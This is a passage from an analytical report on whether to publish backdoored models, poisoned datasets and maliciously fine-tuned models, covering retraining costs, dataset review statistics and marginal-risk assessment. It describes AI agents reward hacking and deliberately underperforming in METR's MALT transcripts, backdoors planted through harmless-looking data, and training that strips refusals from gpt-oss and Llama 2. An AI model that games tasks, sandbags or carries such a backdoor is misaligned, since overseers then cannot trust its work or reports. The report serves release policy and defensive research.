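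Researchers can also choose a harmless behaviour to study, which leaves less to withhold. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model switch to another language when it meets the trigger. The researchers say they chose this behaviour because it involves no harmful content or deception. They released the tools they had trained to break down the models' internal activity into interpretable features. Users must accept a licence that forbids using the tools, or any insights from them, to build models with harmful hidden behaviour. The ban on using insights seems hard to enforce, but the choice of a harmless behaviour protects people even if users ignore the licence.

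Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, took a similar precaution with models that write code. When a request contains a secret phrase, the models write code that contacts a different web address from the one the user asked for. In a real attack, this could send a company's data to the attacker. These models use only addresses with names reserved for testing or documentation, which nobody can register. An attacker could still copy the idea and put a real address in the training data, but could gain nothing from the models as they are.

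Bulut's results show that a safe backdoor can be a useful test, though an obvious one may make detection look too easy. The main backdoor replaced the ending ".test" with ".invalid". A language model that read a one-page summary of the changes in the weights flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor. It flagged 11 of 16 that redirected requests to a look-alike address, and none of the 12 that changed only one character of the address. All these variants used reserved names, so a group can share a harmless backdoor without choosing a conspicuous one.

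### Withholding almost everything

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is about models that fill in many missing words at once instead of writing one word after another. The researchers released no backdoored models, poisoned datasets or automated attack programs, since these would directly enable misuse. They published the paper because this type of model is becoming more common and few people have studied how an attacker could tamper with its training. They accept that their analysis might help someone design a stronger attack, but expect the benefits to defenders to outweigh that risk.

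Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) withheld even more in an earlier paper on removing a model's refusals, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They kept the weights private to prevent direct misuse, and the dataset and exact method private to prevent misuse through replication. OpenAI also withheld the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that it had made for its own tests.

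The table below compares the decisions. A dash means that the group's release statement does not cover the item.

| Project | Models | Data | Code or method | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues) | Released | Released | Released | Auditing research needs many varied models |
| Auditing-game copy (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues) | Released | Released | Described in detail | More public models would speed up auditing research |
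| Kane, Jiao and colleagues | High-risk models withheld | Released | Released | The datasets are too narrow to pose a high risk |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Withheld | Task generators released; attack strings withheld | Released | The training reduced bad behaviour and added no capabilities |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* | Withheld | — | — | The models were only for evaluation |
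| *DACE* | Attacking model withheld | Cleaned version released; full version under an agreement | — | The full material has a high risk of misuse |
| *What the Model Cannot See* | Available to approved researchers | Data generators released | Released | The models are directly usable, while defenders need the details of the method |
| *LLM Forensics* | Interpretability tools released under a licence | — | — | Reproducibility and defensive auditing |
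| *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Withheld | Withheld | Described in the paper; attack programs withheld | The withheld items would directly enable misuse |
| Lermen and colleagues | Withheld | Withheld | Exact method withheld | To prevent direct misuse and misuse via replication |

The purpose of each project explains these decisions better than the danger of the models does. The groups behind AuditBench and the auditing-game copy released models that conceal their behaviour, while Schwarzer and Niekum withheld adapters that make a model slightly better behaved. Other people need a benchmark's models to use it, whereas a paper about a training method can make its point without releasing any.

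### How much does withholding the weights achieve?

If a group withholds a harmful model but publishes the data and the method, anyone who wants the model has to train it themselves. The more money, time and skill that takes, the more protection withholding the model provides.

One example is the model by Kane, Jiao and colleagues that leaves out obvious dangers. It is an adapter for Qwen3-8B, a base model that anyone can download. At two bytes per weight, the base model's eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which would take roughly 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. If the adapter were public too, anyone who already had a computer that could run the harmful model could download both parts and start using it straight away, free of charge.

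Without the adapter, the user has to train one on the published data. The researchers report that this took about 125 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre chip. For a price, the 2026 study of protein language models put 20 hours on one such chip at about 80 dollars, which is 4 dollars an hour. At that rate, the cost is

(125 ÷ 60) hours × 4 dollars per hour ≈ 8.30 dollars

So publishing the adapter saves a skilled user about eight dollars and two hours of computing. Without it, a user who needed five attempts would still spend only about 42 dollars. Withholding the dataset as well would add some work, but not necessarily much, because the researchers generated their examples with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and their paper includes the prompt.

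The cost depends on the training method as well as the size of the model. Schwarzer and Niekum needed 8 to 24 hours on one A100, an older data-centre chip, to fine-tune a model with only 0.6 billion weights. At 4 dollars an hour, that is 32 to 96 dollars. The upper figure is more than ten times the earlier cost, for a much smaller model, but it still would not deter anyone serious.

For someone who has never trained a model, the technical work is a bigger obstacle than the cost. They have to rent a suitable chip, get the training software to work, and recognise whether the finished model does what they wanted. Published code with complete settings removes some of these difficulties, but a beginner might still give up. Withholding the weights therefore offers real protection against casual users.

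But this protection lasts only until someone with the necessary skills trains a copy and uploads it. Beginners can then download the copy as easily as if the original group had released the model. Someone is quite likely to do this for a model that criminals want, since some of the accounts that 10a Labs found already repackage uncensored models on request. Nobody is likely to train a copy of a model that leaves warnings out of its advice. Withholding only the weights therefore works best for models that few malicious users want, and those models need it least.

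Withholding a model's weights offers more protection when the training is long or delicate, and can then cause a meaningful delay even if the group publishes a full description. The original auditing-game model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues replaced this stage with a simpler method because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure that open-source software supports poorly. Many malicious users would struggle with a step that a research team with ties to Anthropic preferred to avoid.

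Withholding the weights also prevents people from unknowingly downloading a backdoored model or reposting it under a misleading name. Retraining carries less of this risk at first, because anyone who trains a copy knows it is backdoored, but they might later share it without a warning.

### What does it cost other researchers?

Honest researchers can also retrain a small model for eight dollars, so cost is rarely a good reason for them to object when a group withholds one. A bigger problem is that the retrained model may not behave like the original, as EleutherAI found with the insecure-code data. Its researchers could tell that the difference was in their model and not their tests because they could run the same tests on the weights that Betley and colleagues had released. This would have been much harder with only the data and the paper.

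The auditing-game copy also differs from its original. Asking the original model to write the user's next message revealed information about the scoring flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of the assistant's behaviour did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that both techniques essentially failed on the copy. The two models also responded differently to newly described flaws. During training, the original became much more inclined to exploit a preference when told that it belonged to a scoring system rather than, say, a mathematician. This gap grew by 11 percentage points in the original but only slightly in the copy.

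Outsiders can examine only the copy, so they cannot tell whether these differences come from the base model or from the simpler training. They also cannot use results from the copy to determine how well a detection method would have worked on the model in the original paper, which is a serious limitation for a study about catching deception.

An unreliable recipe also hinders malicious users, who may follow it and end up with a harmless model. But they can keep trying until something works, and they don't need their model to match anyone else's. Unreliability is a bigger problem for scientists, who need to test two detection methods on the same model to compare them.

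Withholding models does the most harm to defensive research that needs a large collection of them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested a detection method that fine-tunes a suspect model on examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has a hidden tendency of that kind learns the behaviour faster than one without it. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10 to 20% of the adapter's weights. They needed control over the models' weights, so chat access to a hosted version would not have been enough.

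AuditBench also gave the researchers models they had not built. Researchers who test a detection method only on their own models may unintentionally design the models and the method to suit each other. The AuditBench tests took about 72 chip-hours, and the researchers did not have to build any of the hidden behaviours. This is a concrete benefit of the release, but the method still has to be tried in a realistic audit, where nobody knows in advance which behaviour to look for.

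Researchers can sometimes make the models they need instead of relying on other people's. Bulut fine-tuned a model with 270 million weights 1,520 times, producing backdoored versions and 320 ordinary clean ones for measuring false alarms. This was possible because the model was tiny. The follow-up on a model with a billion weights covered only 36 versions, and Bulut describes it as a first check. A researcher doing the same with 70-billion-weight models would need far more computing power or a public collection.

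Withholding nearly all of a study's materials makes it harder for others to develop defences. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* calls for new defences, such as ways to detect unusual activity caused by a trigger and to make a model forget its backdoor. But the researchers released neither the backdoored models nor the poisoned data, so anyone who wants to develop these defences must first recreate the attack. A capable attacker has to do the same work, but the defender must then build the defence as well.

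## What can reading a dataset by hand establish?

Several of the groups that withheld their models still published the training data. To publish data responsibly, a group has to know what it contains, and the obvious way to find out is to read it. Reading some of the examples shows what those examples contain. If they were chosen at random, the reader can also estimate an upper limit on how many similar examples are in the rest. Reading does not show what a model will learn from the data.

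### Inspecting a dataset step by step

MALT, a dataset that METR published in October 2025, contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents attempting 403 software and research tasks. These agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. In some transcripts the agent cheats or deliberately does badly. METR wanted labelled examples of this behaviour to test programs meant to detect it.

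Reading a dataset by hand starts with deciding what counts as harmful. METR began with reward hacking and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and split them into narrower labels such as ignoring instructions or giving up early. It added more labels when reviewers found behaviour that didn't fit, such as an agent writing known answers into its program. A label applies if the agent attempted the behaviour, whether or not it succeeded, which METR concedes can be open to interpretation. For example, one agent abandoned a task after using only half of its allowance, although people and other models had shown that the task was possible. This fits the label for giving up, but it may have been an honest failure.

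The number of bad examples in a dataset depends partly on who wrote the definitions. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined material from eleven public datasets into one collection of reward hacking. It counted MALT's sabotage transcripts as reward hacking, while METR had classified them as sandbagging.

A definition written for research may also leave out what matters for a release. Every reply in the insecure-code data is supposed to contain a security flaw, so a reader checking it before publication would have to look for something worse. Whatever behaviour a dataset is meant to show, readers should look for at least the following.

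| What the reader looks for | How it might turn up | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for harm | A reply with quantities, steps or code that someone could follow | Ask a specialist whether it would work; delete it or take out the crucial details |
| Personal data | A real name with an address, phone number or password | Find out whether the person exists; replace the details |
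| Real targets | Attack code that contacts a real company's server | Substitute an address that nobody can register |
| Wrong labels | A "harmless" comparison example that shows the bad behaviour | Correct the label or drop the example |

Readers can't always answer these questions from the text. In one MALT transcript, an agent finds an email address and a password in a file and reasons that both are probably invented for the test. The agent may well be right, but a reader would have to ask whoever wrote the task to confirm it.

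Next, the group chooses which examples to read. METR looked for reward hacking by checking transcripts with odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model sort some of the transcripts. This is a good way to find rare behaviour, but it can't show how common the behaviour is, and METR warns against using the label counts to estimate this. A group that wants an estimate also needs a random sample.

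METR employees and contractors read 2,690 transcripts and found a labelled behaviour in 1,676 of them. The other 1,014 were benign. METR had instructed the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the 1,676, so only 171 were natural examples. Reading transcripts is slow because they can be very long. Quan and colleagues selected 572 of METR's and had to leave 153 out of their main tests because they exceeded 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 24,000 words.

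To find out whether the labels are reliable, at least two people should read some of the same examples without seeing each other's answers. The raw share of matching answers can mislead when most examples are harmless. If two careless readers each flag 5% of the examples at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time, because both usually answer "harmless". A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

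κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is about 0 for the careless pair and 1 for two readers who always agree. METR's announcement gives no figure for agreement between its reviewers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared human scores with those of their automated judge. Two of them scored model outputs from 24 randomly chosen points in training, using the same instructions as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This supports using the judge, but the two divided the work between them, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have agreed with each other.

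When readers find something dangerous, the group can delete the example or replace the dangerous part. But bad examples in a random sample are also evidence about the examples nobody read. If someone reads 300 of 6,000 examples and finds three with real passwords, the best estimate is that 57 of the unread 5,700 also contain them. Deleting the three achieves very little unless the group then searches the rest for passwords.

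Finally, the group should record what nobody read. Each MALT transcript has a field that shows whether a person reviewed it. Wang and colleagues state that they "did not perform an exhaustive manual audit for offensive content", and that they saw none in the outputs they inspected. For personal data, they relied on the nature of their two source datasets, one of which consists of invented medical conversations. Their statement tells users that the checking is unfinished, but it would be more useful if they had included how many outputs they inspected and how they chose them.

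Such records matter because many datasets are not checked by people. According to Quan and colleagues' inventory, people verified the labels in only two of the eleven datasets and in a small part of a third. Fixed rules supplied the labels in three others, and a language model checked the labels in two more. Another two came with labels that their original makers had assigned, and nobody had verified those in the last one.

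### What the MALT review leaves open

METR presumes that the remaining 8,229 transcripts are benign because it detected none of the behaviours in them and did not instruct the models to misbehave. It estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 natural examples that its reviewers confirmed. Anyone who uses the unreviewed transcripts as examples of good behaviour can expect a fair amount of cheating among them.

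The 6% is uncertain. METR says only that it comes from the reviewed transcripts, which are not typical of the rest. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 transcripts that reviewers confirmed as benign, but only four of the 8,229 that nobody reviewed. Reviewers read 1,053 unprompted transcripts from these two models and found a labelled behaviour in 65 (6.2%), which may be where the estimate comes from. Most of the unreviewed transcripts come from older models, which may misbehave more or less often.

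METR made 7,179 of the transcripts public. It held back the other 3,740 because they involve test tasks that are not yet public. If the transcripts appeared online, future models might learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability the tests measure, a problem known as benchmark contamination. METR also wanted to keep some data unseen. It does not mention misuse as a reason. Researchers who need the full set are invited to ask METR for it.

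People read the transcripts for the same scientific purpose, to make sure that the labels were right, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they also searched for material that could help a criminal. The risk is probably low, since the tasks in the public part were already public. Still, the human review of 2,690 transcripts is evidence about the labels, and a group publishing a more dangerous dataset could not rely on that kind of review to find such material.

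### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of a dataset is bad, and that someone reads n examples chosen at random. Each example is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the reader finds nothing bad, large values of p become implausible, because they would have required too much luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. To find the limit, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

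n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the bad share after a clean sample, often called the rule of three.

If someone reads 300 examples from a dataset of 6,000, the size of the insecure-code data, and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of bad examples is 3/300, or 1%. The dataset could therefore still contain about 60 bad examples. (The exact limit is 58, because the reader draws 300 different examples from a finite dataset.) The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't show that.

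Small numbers of bad examples are easy to miss. If 10 of the 6,000 are bad, the chance that a reader of 300 sees at least one is

1 − (1 − 10/6,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. Making sure that the reader never draws the same example twice raises this only to 40%. For a 95% chance of seeing one of the ten, someone would have to read about 1,550 examples. If there is only one bad example, they would have to read 5,700.

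These figures apply only if the sample is random, rather than picked by keyword or score, and the reader recognises every bad example. If the reader notices only a share s of the bad examples, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). A reader who misses half the bad examples and finds none in 300 can rule out only a bad share above 2%, or 120 examples. A group can estimate s by mixing known bad examples into the sample and measuring the share that readers catch.

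### How many bad examples are too many?

Whether 60 undetected examples would matter depends on the harm. One correct and complete recipe for a dangerous substance can be useful to someone who simply reads it, and one real password can expose its owner. For harms like these, a clean sample of 300 is little reassurance, so the group has to check every example or leave out the whole category that might contain the problem. Checking everything is manageable if the examples are short. At two minutes each, one person could check 6,000 examples in 200 hours, or five working weeks.

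The tolerable number of bad examples can be much higher when the worry is that training on the data will make a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 in each mixture. They saw no misalignment, even mild, until 75% of the code examples were insecure, but 25% was enough for health advice with subtle errors. On these results alone, 60 bad examples in 6,000 would not be a concern.

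But the 75% figure is not a safety limit. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say that their range "is not a lower bound", since earlier research on data poisoning had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. The threshold also depends on how one tests the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of the insecure-code data and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they instructed the model to write its answers inside a code template, which resembles the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, and some misalignment appeared even with 5%.

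If 5% of a dataset's examples were bad, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of them. Reading can therefore still rule out contamination on the scale these experiments tested, but only if the reader can tell which examples are bad.

### Harmless examples can train a harmful model

The list of numbers that made GPT-4o misaligned shows that a dataset can look harmless and still do damage. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that whether a set of examples is harmful can also depend on what other data someone adds to it, which is a bigger problem for anyone who inspects data.

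Researchers instructed a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept a reply only if it was a list of whole numbers in the right format, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, and this created a backdoor. A model trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none of them otherwise.

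Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the original 5,000 examples, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, so the effect doesn't show in normal conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The added lists show the same task without German. Only the name then distinguishes the original examples, so the model links German to the name, which can come up in any conversation.

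Speaking German is harmless, but the same thing happened with worse behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming the scoring of small tasks, each with an instruction saying that only passing the grading script mattered. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, much like the model without this training. When the training set was 20% these examples and 80% clean answers, the rate rose to 15.7%.

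Number lists pass on a trait in this way only if the model that wrote them and the model trained on them start from the same weights. This limits the danger from such lists, but not from other harmless-looking examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues answered 600 requests for the name of a bird, again from Michael, with names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. Models trained on these examples alone rarely behaved as if they lived in the 19th century. When 20,000 modern bird names were added, models did so in more than 70% of their answers to Michael, although the old names made up less than 3% of the mixture. A reader would need to know the history of ornithology to notice anything odd about "Swallow-tailed Hawk", and even then would have no reason to remove it.

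The number of unusual examples still mattered. One of the two models showed the 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers when the mixture contained 600 old names, but in only 7.7% when a mixture of the same size contained 100. Small amounts of contamination may therefore be harmless, but nobody has established a general limit.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of worrying about text that has little effect in training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely tied to misaligned behaviour inside four open-weight models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as artificial questions and answers did. A reader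 looking for offensive passages would miss that the format mattered as well as the content.

The most shocking examples also don't necessarily cause the most misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor, with subtle errors presented in technical detail. The subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment. A group that skims a dataset and deletes whatever looks outrageous may therefore leave in the examples that cause more misalignment.

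Since reading can't reveal these effects, it helps to know where the examples came from. If users learn from a dataset's documentation that a model instructed to be evil wrote the number lists, they have a warning they couldn't get from the numbers themselves. A group that publishes such data should therefore state which model wrote it and under what instructions, even if every example looks dull.

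### Screening with a language model

A language model can cheaply read every example in a large dataset. Quan and colleagues tested six models on 5,021 examples from six of their sources, about half of which showed reward hacking. Running one model over the whole set cost less than five dollars. The best models classified more than 93% of the examples correctly. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean examples, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of those with reward hacking.

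If a screener did as well on a dataset of 6,000 examples with 60 bad ones, it would flag about 53 of the bad examples and 131 clean ones. People could then read those 184 examples and remove the bad ones. If they instead read 300 examples chosen at random, they would find three bad ones on average. Screening is the better way to find rare problems, provided that the screener works about as well on the new data. It would still miss about seven of the 60 bad examples, so it can't guarantee that every dangerous recipe is found.

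That proviso matters because performance varied widely. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of the clean examples. On the hypothetical dataset, it would send people about 2,100 harmless examples, so many that they might as well read the whole dataset. Of the models tested on all six sources, the four strongest also did worse on MALT and TRACE, two collections of long agent transcripts, which are the most tiring material for people to read. Their accuracy there was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other sources, and the share of bad examples they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these two sources differ from the others in several ways besides length.

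Training a screener on known examples did not solve the problem. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on all but one of the sources and tested it on the one left out. Fine-tuning made the model better at ranking bad examples above clean ones for five of the six sources, but much worse for the sixth. A screener trained on last year's harmful datasets may therefore do badly on a new kind. The benchmark also covers only reward hacking, so it doesn't show how well these models would spot working recipes or real people's details. A group can check this by planting known bad examples, as it would to test human readers.

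A screener that judges the content of each example misses what a person would miss, because a list of numbers or the name of a hawk contains nothing objectionable.

### Training a model to see what happens

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a dataset is to fine-tune one on it and ask it questions. This can reveal effects that no one could have predicted from reading the data, and it costs only a few dollars for a small model. If the model turns out misaligned, the group has learned something important about its data, but good behaviour is much harder to interpret.

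The effect of training on a dataset depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced emergent misalignment back to individual training examples. Models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. Results from one small model may therefore be a poor guide to a larger one, and a group that removes the worst examples for one model may leave in the most influential ones for another.

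The effect of a dataset also depends on the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reduced the resulting misalignment by 76.5%, while the model kept almost all of its performance on the coding task. Someone who used such a low rate could easily conclude that the data was fairly safe, but a user training at the usual rate would get a different result.

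A group also has to guess how other people will use the data. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that training on a dataset alone can fail to reveal a backdoor that appears once someone adds clean data of the same kind. Adding such data is normal, and a company might do it hoping to dilute any problems. The result also depends on how the model is questioned, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with a code template. A reasonable test would therefore include at least two training runs, one on the dataset alone and one with matching clean examples, and would question each model both in ordinary language and in the style of the dataset.

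*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Somebody should therefore read a selection of the models' answers before using the rate to decide about a release.

Researchers can also check a trained model's internal activity for signs of misalignment that don't yet appear in its answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a tool that breaks this activity down into about two million patterns, and found one that is active on text by morally dubious characters. This pattern became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. It works as an early warning for this kind of misalignment, but they found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so it might not respond to an unfamiliar fault. Outsiders who fine-tune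 GPT-4o can't run this check because its weights are private, but they can do something similar with open-weight models, as Vetter and colleagues did with four.

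## How is marginal uplift measured?

Once a group has tested its model, it knows how the model behaves, but it still has to work out the marginal uplift from publishing it. The group can express this as a difference: the harm it expects if it publishes, minus the harm it expects if malicious users have to rely on the best available substitute. If the same people would try either way, and each success would do the same damage, then

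marginal uplift = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

where N is the number of malicious users, p₁ is each user's chance of success with the release, p₀ is the chance with the best substitute, and L is the loss from one success.

Suppose a group wants to publish a model that writes scam emails. All the numbers in this example are invented. A thousand fraudsters would use such a model, and each successful fraud costs the victim 2,000 dollars. A fraudster succeeds 6% of the time with the new model and 5% of the time with the best model that is already public. The marginal uplift is

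1,000 × (0.06 − 0.05) × 2,000 dollars = 20,000 dollars

If fraudsters succeed only 1% of the time without AI, a group that compared its model against that baseline would estimate the marginal uplift at 100,000 dollars, five times the correct figure.

The formula also assumes that the release attracts no new offenders. If the model is so easy to use that 500 more people take up fraud, the group has to calculate the expected harm with and without the release separately:

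(1,500 × 0.06 × 2,000) − (1,000 × 0.05 × 2,000) = 80,000 dollars

Of this, 60,000 dollars comes from the new fraudsters.

Marginal uplift is much harder to estimate for rare disasters. If ten people want to build a weapon that would do a trillion dollars of damage, and the release raises each one's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, the marginal uplift is ten million dollars in expected damage. No experiment could detect such a small change in probability, so the group would have to rely on judgement.

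### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for assessing "marginal risk", the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and older technology. The steps are adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of the paper's examples is sexual images altered to show real people without their consent.

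| Step | What the group has to work out | Answer for altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups, who target people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 such images of women |
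| Existing defences | What already protects people | Platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across sites |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it easily |
| Difficulty of defending | Whether new or better defences could keep up | Nobody can withdraw models that run on a phone or laptop, but sites can remove versions made for this purpose |
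| Stated uncertainty | What the conclusion depends on | Even if large platforms act, people may share the images on small or encrypted ones |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. Although the general image models are already public, they consider it feasible and justified to act against versions fine-tuned for this abuse. A fine-tuned model can add to the risk even when anyone can download its base model.

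Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. But the researchers wrote this in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have since become far better at hacking, so anyone who wants to rely on that conclusion now would need to go through the steps again.

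They also used the framework to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They scored the studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons as offering no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. But it had not established how much risk existed without the model, and much of the same information was already on the internet.

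Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but its evidence is not enough to show that open models increase the risk. They also think the gaps explain why the debate had been so heated, since researchers made different assumptions and examined different steps. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

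Completing all six steps does not settle whether to publish. The framework has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or for counting what society loses if a group keeps its model private. It also covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous someone else could make the model. Other developers had usually reported how often their finished model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after fine-tuning it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning,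 it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods on the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion weights.

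The researchers carried out two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its performance on general tests. The other kind aimed to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and had it practise using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking puzzles.

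Since a developer can't fix an open-weight model after release, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to what gpt-oss would add to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They compared it with three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also included a commercial research tool, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser would help an open model.

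The researchers used OpenAI's o3 as their closed comparison model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker might get out of the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

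| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
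| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than its rivals |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was weakest at finding errors in laboratory instructions, where it scored below the experts' 54% even though the researchers had created extra training material for this task.

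Training for cybersecurity helped very little. After training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, gpt-oss did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and it still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

The gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures also came from problems largely unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The other techniques the researchers tried added no more than four percentage points.

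An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before making that many attempts.

### Why OpenAI released one model and withheld the others

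Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology but would not significantly advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI withheld the maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the researchers described the training only in outline. They judged that the value of being open about their tests outweighed the risk of an attacker learning something from the outline.

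The decisions to release a base model and to release a harmful version of it depend on different baselines. Without gpt-oss, a malicious user could have used a rival open model. Once gpt-oss was public, the best substitute for a maliciously fine-tuned version was gpt-oss itself, plus whatever further training the user could manage. A novice might not manage much, because assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A group can therefore have good reason to publish a base model but withhold a harmful version of it.

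It is less clear how much the withheld models would have helped. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser better. Removing refusals takes few resources, and the released gpt-oss can already use a browser, so a novice with an uncensored copy would probably get much of the benefit without specialist data. The withheld cybersecurity model was barely better than the public one. OpenAI's decision to withhold the models was sensible because outsiders had little need for them, but it probably prevented less harm than one might expect from the attacker's imagined budget.

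### How good was the comparison?

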